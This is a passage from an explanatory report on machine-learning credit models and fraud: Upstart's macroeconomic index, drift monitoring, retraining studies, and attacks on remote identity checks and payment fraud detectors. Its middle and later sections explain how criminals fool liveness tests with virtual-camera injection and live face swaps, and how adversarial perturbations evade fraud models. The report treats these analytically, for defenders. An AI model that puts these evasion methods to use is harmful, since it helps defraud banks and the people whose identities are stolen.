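The shock is smaller if the lender has already allowed for bad conditions. Upstart (2026) says it builds its current estimate of the economy into the price of new loans. If it priced the middle pool at an index of 1.5, it would forecast a default rate of 7.5%, and a rise to 1.7 would add only one percentage point. Investors are hurt when the index rises after the loan is made, as happened to anyone who bought loans priced during the stimulus.

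Multiplying every borrower's risk by the same number is a simplification. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), finance chief Sanjay Datta says the index was around 1.2 or 1.3 for subprime borrowers, who have poor credit records, and "quite a bit higher" for people with credit scores in the low to mid-700s. Such differences can also make the model's ranking of borrowers wrong. For example, if defaults rise by a factor of 1.6 in a safer group, from 4% to 6.4%, and by a factor of 1.25 in a riskier group, from 5% to 6.25%, the group that the model rates as safer becomes the riskier one.

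To calculate the index, Upstart adds the calendar date to the model's inputs. Its analysts can then change only the date for a given borrower and see how much the predicted risk changes. Upstart attributes this change to the economy, because the model already accounts for thousands of details about borrowers and loans. Upstart also finds that the index correlates highly with the savings rate, inflation and interest rates.

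But if those details miss something else that raises defaults across the board in a given month, such as a decline in the quality of applicants, it will also look like an effect of the economy. Upstart (2026) reports that the index was between 1.4 and 1.5 for much of 2025, well above the long-run average of 1.0. Either the economy was unusually hard on Upstart's borrowers, or the baseline reflects conditions that have not returned.

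### The overreaction of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Upstart's model became too cautious. The index rose by almost 0.2 before falling back, and the rise led the model to approve fewer people, set higher interest rates and offer smaller loans. Borrowers were also repaying early more often, which reduced the interest each loan would earn and pushed rates up further.

Upstart received more than two million applications in the third quarter, the most in over three years. But its conversion rate, the share of applications that become loans, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. At the earlier rate, it would have made about 69,000 more loans, worth roughly $460 million at the average loan size of $6,670. That is close to the difference between the $2.9 billion Upstart lent and the $3.3 billion analysts had expected.

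Girouard told analysts that the model was moving quickly and "I think maybe overreacting". Paul Gu, then the chief technology officer, attributed part of the reaction to sampling error. Upstart has a lot of data, but the model also monitors particular groups, such as federal employees, for higher default risk, and a small group's default rate can change by chance. For example, in a group of 5,000 borrowers with a true default rate of 5%, the observed rate will usually be between 4.4% and 5.6%. If a model takes 5.6% as a sign that the economy has worsened, it will raise prices unnecessarily. Gu said that new techniques had reduced this measurement error by about half.

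Girouard also argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts. The invented lender's costs alone do not support this. It breaks even at a default rate of 10%, so declining someone with a 9% risk gives up an expected £50, and approving someone with an 11% risk loses an expected £50. The argument makes more sense for Upstart, because too much caution costs it some fees, whereas too little causes losses for its funders, who had shown in 2022 that they could leave quickly.

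Analysts were less satisfied. Upstart's shares fell 14.8% after the results, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). John Hecht of Jefferies, an investment bank, found the company's explanation "confusing" and out of line with the rest of the market. David Scharf of Citizens wrote that such "misreads" raised doubts about how much Upstart's model differed from those of other machine-learning lenders. On the call, an analyst from JPMorgan pointed out that two competitors, LendingClub and SoFi, had reported very strong growth in lending.

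Girouard replied that a lender can always find a way to grow, and that Upstart does not overrule its model. Its loans were performing very well at the time, which fits both the company's view that the model was sound and the view that it was turning away good customers. Upstart cannot tell which is right because it has no repayment records for the people it declined. Girouard resisted calling the episode a false negative, but a few minutes later his co-founder Gu conceded that, in hindsight, "you could call that a bit of a false negative".

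### The index and Upstart's lending in 2026

Upstart put the index at 1.50 on September 3, 2026, the same as a month earlier. It had risen from 1.43 in April to 1.49 in May, still below its early 2024 levels, according to a June press release from Upstart (2026).

Upstart revises old values, which makes some comparisons unreliable. In the same release, Upstart (2026) lowered April's figure from 1.46 to 1.43 and raised March's from 1.37 to 1.38. Earlier in the year, the company had changed when it counts partial charge-offs, where a lender writes off part of a loan. It applied the change to all its past loans and reported that long-term levels stayed broadly the same.

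Values in the current series are therefore comparable with one another, but may not be comparable with figures from old press releases. The correction to April's figure was half the size of the rise from April to May, so a later revision may erase a small monthly change.

Upstart's lending has grown since the 2025 episode. Ehsan (2026), in *Upstart's CEO Keeps Buying the Stock, and Now Its Co-Founder Is Too*, reports that the company made $4.12 billion of loans in the third quarter of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier. But daily volume fell 9% from September to October, and Upstart cut its profit forecast. Ehsan points to higher inflation and interest rates, which make the loans more expensive to fund. Gu, who became chief executive in May 2026, has been buying the shares as they fall.

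### How banks monitor drift

A bank can look for drift before any borrower defaults by comparing new applications with the training records. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. Analysts divide a field, or the score itself, into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band then and now. If e is the share in a band when the bank built the model and a is the share today, then:

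PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if no share has changed, and any change makes it larger. The table applies the formula to the invented lender after a new broker started sending mostly applicants with high debts.

| Debt ratio | Share in training data (e) | Share now (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
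| 10% | 33.3% | 16.7% | −0.167 | −0.693 | 0.116 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 16.7% | −0.167 | −0.693 | 0.116 |
| 30% | 33.3% | 66.7% | +0.333 | +0.693 | 0.231 |

The total PSI is 0.46. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 calls for an investigation, so this result would alert the lender's analysts. Yet the change did not harm the model, which still predicted all 200 defaults. In the recession, defaults doubled while the mix of applicants stayed the same, so the PSI would have been zero.

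PSI detects only changes in the mix of applicants. To detect a change in how risky applicants with the same details are, a bank has to compare its predictions with whether borrowers repaid.

### Why loan outcomes arrive too late

Many credit models predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within 12 months of receiving the loan. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) point out in *PDx* that even the newest training data are therefore a year old when the model goes into use.

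The delay was a particular problem after the stimulus. A lender that retrained its model in January 2022 could use only loans made by January 2021, because later loans were not yet 12 months old. Borrowers had government money in their accounts for much of that time. If this support had halved a normal default rate of 10%, the retrained model would have predicted 5% for borrowers whose default rate was about to return to 10%. A model trained before the pandemic could have been more accurate.

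Lenders can detect trouble sooner by tracking missed payments instead of waiting for defaults. According to Upstart, a default comes three to five months after the first missed payment, so its models predict how borrowers move from month to month between being up to date and various stages of lateness. But many people who miss a payment catch up again, so missed payments are a less reliable sign than defaults. A lender that relies on them will sometimes react to a false alarm, as Upstart's experience in 2025 suggests.

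### Tests on LendingClub loans from later years

Two 2026 studies trained models on old LendingClub loans and tested them on later ones, which is closer to what a lender does than splitting the loans at random. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) trained three kinds of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% for the 2013 loans to 23.3% for the 2016 loans.

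Ranking did not get worse. The best model, a form of gradient boosting, had an AUC of 0.652 on unseen loans from 2013 and 0.659 on those from 2016. New models trained on 2016 loans improved the AUC by less than 0.02. But predicted default rates were off by an average of seven to eight percentage points. Shoeibi and colleagues then shifted all of a model's scores by one constant (on the scale of z, the sum in the invented lender's formula), which removed between 64% and 93% of the error. Similarly, applying one correction to every score repaired the invented lender's model in the recession.

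A lender could not have made the same correction in 2016, because Shoeibi and colleagues chose the constant using the actual default rate for that year's loans. They also warn that the rise in defaults may be partly an artefact of the public data, which leave out loans that were still running. A 2016 borrower who defaulted early would be included, while one who was still paying on time might not be, which would make 2016 look worse than it was.

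The test also does not rule out smaller changes in how borrowers' details relate to default. The researchers altered the 2016 outcomes to check whether their method would detect the changes. It responded clearly only to the largest alteration, which changed 9.2% of outcomes, and only with one kind of model.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, asked how often a lender should update its model. They trained a gradient-boosting model on loans from before 2010 and tested four update policies on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. In the table, the calibration gap is the average difference between predicted and actual default rates. Instability is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in the calibration gap. Rahman and Tabassum assigned each retraining a cost of five units and each recalibration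 a cost of one.

| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration gap | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update only after enough drift | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration made the predicted rates more accurate on average but less steady. Each correction fitted the previous year's loans, including their chance variations, and the next year's loans were different. Retraining every year gave the best ranking. The drift-based policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, and improved AUC by more than half as much.

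The differences in stability are too small to guide the choice of policy, since the margins of error overlap and there are only nine yearly results. Rahman and Tabassum also set the drift thresholds using data from the same nine years, which a real lender could not have done in advance. The biggest problem is that the experiment uses the final results of one year's loans to correct the scores for the next. LendingClub loans run for three or five years, so a lender would not yet have had most of those results.

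The gain from retraining also seems to conflict with Shoeibi and colleagues, who found that new models ranked borrowers only slightly better. One likely reason is that the 2010 model was trained on only two and a half years of loans, from when LendingClub was new, so retraining added more data as well as newer data. Neither study covers the pandemic.

### The risks of retraining

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces. It may learn from temporary conditions such as the stimulus, or from false records an attacker has planted. It also learns mainly from people the previous model approved. Even if the new model is better, its scores may be on a different scale, and the bank may then have to reset its lending thresholds and have its risk committee approve the new ones.

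Amed and colleagues propose a contest to reduce these risks. Each month, the lender trains challengers on the latest data and compares them with the current model, the champion, on loans made after the training period. The lender replaces the champion only if a challenger does better. In their tests on peer-to-peer, business and car loans, groups of decision trees identified defaulters best but needed frequent updates, while logistic regression and neural networks lost more accuracy over time. The contest protects against a bad retraining only if the comparison loans resemble future ones. In January 2022, a challenger trained on the stimulus period would probably have beaten an older champion, because the newest loans with known outcomes were also from that period.

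### A Chinese lender after a credit squeeze

Machine learning can cope better than older methods when conditions change. In *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared a large Chinese financial technology company's model with traditional ones, using records of individual loans from May to September 2017. They tested the models in normal times and after China changed its rules on shadow banking (lending outside the regular banking system), which reduced the supply of credit and made conditions harder for borrowers. After the change, the company's model predicted losses and defaults better than the traditional models did.

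The company's model had two advantages, machine learning and data that traditional models do not use, so its success is not evidence for the algorithm alone. The shock also differed from Covid, because credit became scarcer, whereas in the pandemic governments paid people's bills for a time and then stopped. A model can also beat its rivals and still predict far too few defaults. All three models that Shoeibi and colleagues tested, including logistic regression, predicted far too few for the 2016 loans. A bank that went back to a traditional scorecard in a downturn would still have to recalibrate it, as British banks found in 2020.

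## Face checks deceived when accounts are opened and loans requested

A credit model scores the person named on the application, so even a perfectly accurate score is useless if somebody else is applying in that person's name. At a branch, an employee can compare the customer with the passport. Group-IB, a cybersecurity company that sells fraud detection, says most financial institutions now let people prove their identity online. Models do much of the comparing there. Criminals have fooled these models with altered photos and videos to open accounts, request loans and get into other people's accounts. Several of these attacks have led to prison sentences, whereas the attacks on LendingClub models all took place in laboratories.

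### How a remote identity check works

The applicant photographs a passport or identity card. Software reads the details, looks for signs of forgery and crops out the portrait. The applicant then takes a selfie, and a face-matching model compares it with the portrait. A liveness test checks that the selfie comes from a real person present at that moment.

The face-matching model is a neural network that turns each face into a list of numbers, usually several hundred. It learns to give two pictures of the same person similar lists. The software then measures how closely the two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

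similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lists' lengths. With only two numbers per face, a portrait at (3, 4) and a selfie at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A stranger's selfie at (4, −3) has a similarity of zero to the portrait. If the bank sets its threshold at 0.6, the first selfie passes and the stranger's fails. A higher threshold lets in fewer impostors but turns away more customers with old passport photos.

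Liveness tests are either passive, checking an ordinary selfie or video for signs of fakery, or active, requiring the applicant to do something such as turn their head or smile.

A criminal can choose which of these checks to attack. A face swap puts the victim's face on the criminal's body, so the face-matching model correctly finds that the selfie matches the victim's passport, and only the liveness test can catch the fraud. If the criminal instead forges a passport with their own portrait, the selfie is live and the faces match, so only the document check can catch it.

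### False faces and false video

In a presentation attack, the criminal holds an object up to the camera, such as a printed photo, a mask or a screen playing a video. The camera records traces of the object, such as the texture of the paper or the glare of the screen. Developers train liveness tests to detect these traces.

An injection attack bypasses the camera. The criminal runs a "virtual camera" on a phone or computer, a program that sends a prepared video to the bank's app as if it came from the lens. Because the criminal controls the device, they don't need to break into the bank's servers. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, explains that injected images may have no traces of paper, printing or a camera sensor. A model that looks for those traces can therefore accept an injected fake that it would have caught if the criminal had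 held it up to the camera on a screen.

Random instructions stop a video recorded in advance, because its maker could not know what the bank would ask. In a live face swap, however, the criminal can turn their own head as instructed while the software draws the victim's face making the same movement. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes a security study which found that leading commercial liveness services often checked whether the movement was right but did less to check where the video came from.

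### 46 accounts at ABN AMRO

*Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (DutchNews.nl, 2026) reports that prosecutors told the Amsterdam district court a Dutch man had opened 46 accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam. For the selfies, the man used doctored images of his own face, which got past the bank's identity check.

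The fraud came to light when one application paired a woman's identity card with a selfie of a man. The defendant said he knew nothing about the deepfakes (realistic images or videos made or altered with AI). He claimed he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had taken over his computer and made the images. But several of the images were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. In June, van Dijke (2026) reported in *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* that he was sentenced to two and a half years in prison.

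Prosecutors sought €6,240 in compensation for the bank, or about €136 per account. This excludes any harm to the people whose names he used, or to anyone whose stolen money went through the accounts before transaction monitoring caught it. The case also does not prove that injection works against a bank. iProov (2026), which sells liveness tests and so has a commercial interest in the case, notes that public reports do not show whether the man uploaded the images or injected them.

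### Loan applications at an Indonesian lender

Injection is better documented at an Indonesian lender that Group-IB does not name. In late August 2024, the lender reported a deepfake fraud in its mobile app, which already had tamper protection, followed by face matching and a liveness test. Group-IB found more than 1,100 attempts to get loan applications past these checks with AI-altered photos.

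The fraudsters used stolen identity documents and changed the clothing and hairstyle in the victim's photo, presumably to pass it off as a new selfie. Some of their devices had a virtual camera app. The attempts came from 45 devices, with an average of about 24 attempts per device, and many of the Android devices had identical technical details. Group-IB concluded that the fraudsters had probably copied the lender's app many times on the same phone, with each copy looking like a separate customer's device.

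Group-IB says the fraudsters got past the lender's defences, but it describes the same total of 1,100 as both "attempts" and "fraudulent accounts" and does not say how many loans were paid out. It estimates possible losses across Indonesia at $138.5 million over three months. It applies this lender's fraud rate of 0.05% to 166.2 million people of working age, which gives 83,100 cases. At $5,000 per loan, the total should be $415.5 million. The published figure is exactly a third of that, so Group-IB may have calculated a monthly average and labelled it as the three-month total. Neither figure measures real losses, because Group-IB assumes that everyone of working age is as exposed as this lender's users and that every attempt succeeds.

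Group-IB later recorded 8,065 injection attempts against one institution's loan checks between January and August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. That is about 1,000 a month, not counting any attempts Group-IB failed to detect.

### Chinese prosecutions from 2021 to 2026

An earlier injection attack got past a government face check in China. Prosecutors in Shanghai said a criminal group had bought personal information and high-definition photos on the black market and used them to pass the face check on the tax authority's platform. The group's shell company could then issue fake tax invoices. Vumetric's *Pair accused of turning photos into vids* (2021) describes how the two defendants turned the photos into videos with a widely available app, then used a phone that sent these videos to the platform instead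 of the camera's picture.

Reports of the case disagree about what the figure of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) represents. Biometric Update wrote that the pair netted that amount, but South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives it as the value of the fake invoices. Sellers of fake invoices don't normally receive the amount printed on them, so the group probably earned far less.

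More recent Chinese cases involve financial platforms, and the known thefts are small. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects press reports of AI incidents and publishes AI-written summaries of them. Its *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people, used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts and stole 15,996 yuan. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) describes a student in Changsha who used generated face videos to pass payment platforms' checks, stole more than 50,000 yuan and went to prison. Both men attacked existing accounts, but face checks serve the same purpose when a customer opens a new one.

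### Cases in which people were deceived

The largest deepfake losses come from a different kind of fraud, in which criminals use AI to impersonate people. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reports that criminals took €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram this way. In an earlier case, an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with a fake finance chief.

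The criminals in these frauds deceived people, so the losses can't be used to estimate how often a face-matching model or liveness test fails. Requiring employees to call back on a known number before they send money is a remedy for this kind of fraud, but it would not protect an automated check. A trick that works on a model may also work on every application that goes through the same software, whereas a caller has to persuade each employee separately.

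Police in Spain arrested a man they accuse of making 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates, which people use to sign documents online. His face-changing software failed briefly during a live video check and showed his real face, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). The article does not make clear whether an employee or a model was judging the video, so the case is weak evidence about either.

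### Claims about how common the attacks are

Estimates of how often criminals attack these checks come mainly from companies with something to sell. BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud attempts grow over 2,000 percent* reports that Signicat, which sells identity checks, found a 2,137% increase in deepfake fraud attempts over three years. That is about 22 times as many attempts, but the total could still be small if there were very few at the start. Ant International, a payments company, told Fortune (2025) that more than 70% of new enrolments in some markets "may be" deepfake attempts. At the Indonesian lender, the rate was about 0.05% of users. Attackers may concentrate on a few markets, but so large a gap also suggests that the companies count different things.

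### How document, face and liveness checks did in US tests

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested all three parts of the identity check without relying on vendors' figures. Its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally set a minimum "threshold" and a stricter "goal" for each measure.

Face matching did best in the test, which used 16 systems and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met every threshold and five met every goal, but three systems rejected more than half of genuine matches. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim. Only seven of the 16 systems kept these errors to an acceptable level.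 The test with similar impostors is more relevant for a bank because a criminal can choose whose documents to use.

Document checks did much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries, and only one did reasonably well at both stopping forgeries and accepting real documents. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of 12 passive liveness systems met the threshold for stopping attacks, compared with three of six active ones. The table shows results for some of the document and liveness systems.

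| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine cases refused |
|---|---|---|
| Document check 4 | over 10% | over 97% |
| Document check 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Active liveness 2 | 0% | about 6% |
| Active liveness 5 (Idemia) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Passive liveness 9 (Paravision) | 1.7% | under 0.5% |

Document check 4 rejected nearly every real document and still accepted more than a tenth of the forgeries. The liveness systems in the table are among the best in the test, and their results apply only to presentation attacks.

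### Laboratory tests of injected video

Testing for injection attacks is newer. The European technical specification for it, CEN/TS 18099, does not cover presentation attacks, which have a separate standard, so a product can pass one kind of test without being tested for both. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that an international standard is planned for 2027.

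The published results are almost perfect. A laboratory spent 40 days testing iProov's product and found no injection method that worked, according to Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4*. The product rejected 1.3% of genuine users, according to iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*. Another laboratory, BixeLab, tried 600 injections on a product from Aware, which blocked them all and accepted all 300 genuine users, according to *Aware’s Intelligent Liveness Blocks 600 Injection Attacks, Achieves 0% Error Rate*.

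Even with zero successes in 600 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be one in 200. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^600, which is 5% when p is about 0.5%. The attempts were not really independent, because BixeLab used ten kinds of fake and four ways to inject them. A criminal might also find a kind of fake that BixeLab did not test.

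Vendors also have little reason to announce a failure. Oz Forensics publicised its own error-free result in a LinkedIn post, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*. In contrast, *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of commercial age checks on adult websites, found that no provider resisted every combination of fake and delivery method. Those checks are easier to fool than a bank's because the face only has to look old enough, not match a passport.

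### Forgeries the detector has not seen

A deepfake detector learns from fakes made with particular tools, and a new tool can leave different flaws in its output. Criminals can therefore cause distribution shift themselves by changing software.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector on two live face-swap tools absent from its training data. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks through a virtual camera. The detector's ranking accuracy (AUC) was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and rose to 0.988 when averaged over a series of random gestures. Gestures force the face-swap software to draw the face at odd angles or behind a hand, where it makes more mistakes.

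Covering part of the face made detection worse against one of the tools, lowering the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840. This may be because the researchers had switched on that tool's setting for handling objects in front of the face, but they did not test the tool with the setting off. Attackers took longer to complete the gestures, typically 3.6 or 4.0 seconds depending on the tool, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users.

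The complete system, which also required people to finish each gesture in time, missed two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and refused four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). These rates are rough because there were only six volunteers. Firc and colleagues excluded sessions that timed out and did not record how many, so the refusal rate could be higher in practice.

Deepfake detectors can do much worse outside the laboratory. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 232 images and 173 videos from social media, mostly political deepfakes. The best detector from a university or government had an AUC of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. Commercial detectors generally did better, but also struggled. Social media sites compress and resize images and videos, which can hide the flaws that detectors rely on. A bank that records its own video should therefore have an easier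 task.

### The cost of false alarms

Even a good liveness test produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a lender has 2 million applicants, of whom 1,100 are fraudsters, close to the rate in the Indonesian case. If Paravision's error rates from the US test also held for injected video, the lender would catch about 1,081 fraudsters and miss 19. It would also refuse up to 10,000 genuine applicants, so only about one in ten of those refused would be a fraudster. With the error rates Firc and colleagues found, it would refuse about 222,000 genuine applicants, and only one in roughly 200 of those refused would be a fraudster.

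A bank can reduce these errors by using evidence from outside the picture. Two dozen loan applications from one phone are suspicious however convincing the faces are. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues at Verigram (2025) trained a model to recognise virtual cameras from technical data about the session. In *Virtual camera detection*, they report that the method reduces the risk of injected video getting through. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes using motion sensors, because a handheld phone moves slightly during a selfie, whereas a mounted or simulated one may stay unnaturally still.

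## Fraud-detection models facing criminals who adapt

A criminal who has stolen a card or taken over an account still has to get a payment past the bank's fraud-detection model. Unlike a loan applicant, a thief may make dozens of attempts in a day and learn at once which ones went through. Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026).

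### How a bank scores a payment in real time

A card payment reaches the bank as a short record with the card number, the amount, the time and the shop. For an online transfer, the record includes the recipient's account and the internet address of the customer's device. These fields reveal little on their own, since £400 at an electronics shop is normal for one customer and suspicious for another.

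The bank's software therefore looks up the customer's earlier payments and calculates figures from them, such as the number of payments in the last hour or the average amount over 30 days. Suppose payments on a card have averaged £40 over the past 30 days. A £400 payment is ten times that average, but it would hardly stand out on a card that averages £300. Many banks also calculate figures for the shop's card terminal, such as how many recent payments there turned out to be fraudulent.

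These totals can far outnumber the original fields. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) derived 174 candidate model inputs from fewer than ten fields per transfer, including the number of transfers to the same recipient in the past day and the time since the customer last used the same internet address.

The model turns the fields and totals into a score, usually alongside rules that employees have written. If the score is too high, the bank stops the payment and may freeze the card, all while the customer waits at the till. Investigators later review some of the flagged payments, but they rarely look at the ones the model passed.

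### Late labels and changing habits

To train the model, the bank needs labels that show which past payments were frauds. Investigators can label a flagged payment within hours or days. For the rest, the bank depends on customers to notice the fraud and complain, which may take weeks, and some customers never notice. Until someone complains, a missed fraud stays in the records as an honest payment. If a complaint takes six weeks and the bank retrains its model every two weeks, the bank will train about three models on the wrong label.

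The labels that arrive quickly are the least informative because they come from payments the current model already flagged as suspicious. A new model trained only on those labels learns little about the frauds the current model missed.

The data drift even when nobody is trying to fool the model. In December, honest customers spend more than usual at shops they have never used before. This is data drift, and it causes false alarms. If thieves steal card details from a petrol station, payments that used to be harmless on those cards become risky, which is concept drift. Thieves also switch methods when one stops working. The old method gradually disappears from recent records, and a model retrained on them may no longer recognise it if it comes back.

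Banks can respond by retraining often and giving more weight to recent payments. In the simulated bank that Paladini and colleagues built, a payment from six months ago counted 37% as much as one made today. This weighting helps the model keep up with customers' habits, but it also gives the most influence to the newest payments, whose labels are least certain.

### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model detects 90% of the frauds and wrongly stops 0.5% of the 999,000 honest payments. Thieves then disguise some of their payments, and detection falls to 60%. The bank lowers its threshold, which brings detection back to 90% but raises the false-alarm rate to 2%.

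| Situation | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest payments stopped | Share of stopped payments that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evasion | 900 | 100 | 4,995 | 15.3% |
| Evasion, same threshold | 600 | 400 | 4,995 | 10.7% |
| Evasion, lower threshold | 900 | 100 | 19,980 | 4.3% |

With the lower threshold, the bank catches 300 more frauds but stops 14,985 more honest payments, or about 50 for each extra fraud. If every false alarm costs £5 in staff time and lost business, the bank spends about £250 to catch one more fraud, which is worthwhile only if the average fraud costs more. So the thieves have harmed the bank even if the lower threshold stops all their disguised payments.

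The bank may also be slow to notice the evasion. The number of stopped payments falls from 5,895 to 5,595, only a 5% drop, which could easily be due to a quiet week. Accuracy is even less useful as a warning, because it falls from 99.49% to 99.46% while the number of missed frauds quadruples.

A false-alarm rate of 2% is not extreme by research standards. Paladini and colleagues' six detectors caught 90% to 94% of frauds in an ordinary test, but they also flagged 4.4% to 9.4% of honest transfers.

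### An attack that transfers between models

In 2021, Fursov and colleagues attacked neural networks that read a customer's whole sequence of bank payments. They showed that adding a few generated payments to the end of the sequence could make the networks give wrong predictions.

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks transfer between two kinds of model. They used a public dataset of 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the same payments, then attacked the regression with FGSM, the one-step gradient method from the credit experiments. They gave the attack full access to the regression's weights.

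The share of frauds that the regression caught fell from 92% to 56%. Fok and colleagues then tried 36 of the altered frauds on the random forest, which missed 34 of them. They report this as a 94% transferability rate, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 99%. The two models had also learned from the same data, as in some of the credit experiments.

The regression's detection rate stayed at 56% even when the researchers made larger changes. They suggest that large changes move frauds too far from their original values to help the attack, but this doesn't fit a model that adds up weighted fields, because a larger change in the right direction should always lower the score further. Instead, the computer may be rounding the gradient to zero when the model is almost certain that a payment is fraudulent, which would make FGSM leave the record unchanged.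 If so, the experiment understates what an attacker with full knowledge could do.

A more basic problem is that a thief can choose a transaction's amount and time but has no direct way to set the other 28 numbers in the dataset. To protect customers' privacy, its publishers had replaced most of the original fields with these anonymous numbers, each a mixture of several fields. In an example that Fok and colleagues give, the attack changed all 28 by about 2.2, but it changed the amount only from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time by about two seconds. The experiment therefore shows that two different models can share a weakness, but not that a thief could exploit it.

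### Lunghi's objection to standard attacks

Daniele Lunghi, a computer scientist at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, makes this objection in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023). He and his colleagues argue that standard attacks suit fraud detection badly, mainly because of the computed totals. Such an attack finds the values that would fool the model, but a thief can only submit payments, and would have to find a series of real ones that produces those values when the bank combines them with the card's history. Lunghi and his colleagues consider this extremely hard and sometimes impossible.

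The card with 20 payments averaging £40 shows why. Suppose an attack finds that a £400 purchase would pass if the 30-day average were £100. The thief could raise the average to £100 by making 12 payments of £200, since £3,200 divided by 32 payments is £100. But 12 payments in an afternoon would raise another total, the number of payments in the past day. The thief would also have spent £2,400 on the card to disguise a £400 purchase, and would need to know the card's history to work this out. The thief can't change some totals at all, such as the recent number of frauds at the shop's terminal.

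Lunghi and colleagues list several other obstacles for attackers. Every stolen card costs money, and the bank may block it after a failed attempt, whereas attacks on image models often assume thousands of free tries. A payment that goes through can also mislead the thief, because it may still lead investigators to block the card later. The bank may also retrain the model before the thief has learned what works.

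Thieves have one advantage over people who attack image models. An altered photo usually has to look normal to a person, but investigators review only a small share of payments, so a thief can get away with a strange payment if the model passes it.

The newest evidence on the main objection supports Lunghi. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the network. They counted the decisions that the attack could change while keeping the record valid. In a test set of about 11,800 payments, the attack changed an average of 93.7 decisions when it could alter any field and 4.3 when it could alter only the fields a thief might control.

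The same restriction did not protect a LendingClub credit model, because applicants control fields that the model relies on, such as income and loan amount. The number of successful attacks rose from 2,071 to 2,832, probably because attacks that left the other fields unchanged broke fewer rules. On simulated card payments, the count fell only from 17 to 13. Hidden fields therefore protect a model only if the model gives them enough weight, and a bank has to check this for its own model.

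In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella and colleagues (2021) adapted three attacks to financial records, and all three succeeded every time on a public set of German loans. When the researchers tried altered frauds on a production fraud-detection system, it accepted 13.6% of them. Some of those might have passed unaltered, since every detector misses some frauds, but a 13.6% success rate would still be profitable for a thief with plenty of cheap cards.

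Lunghi does not conclude that banks can ignore the problem. A bank that underestimates the threat may be defenceless against a new attack, while one that overestimates it loses accuracy every day to guard against an attack that may never happen.

### FRAUD-RLA, which learns by trial and error

Lunghi later helped design an attack that works within these limits. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides a payment's fields into those the thief can set, those they can only see, and those they can neither see nor set. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earn a reward.

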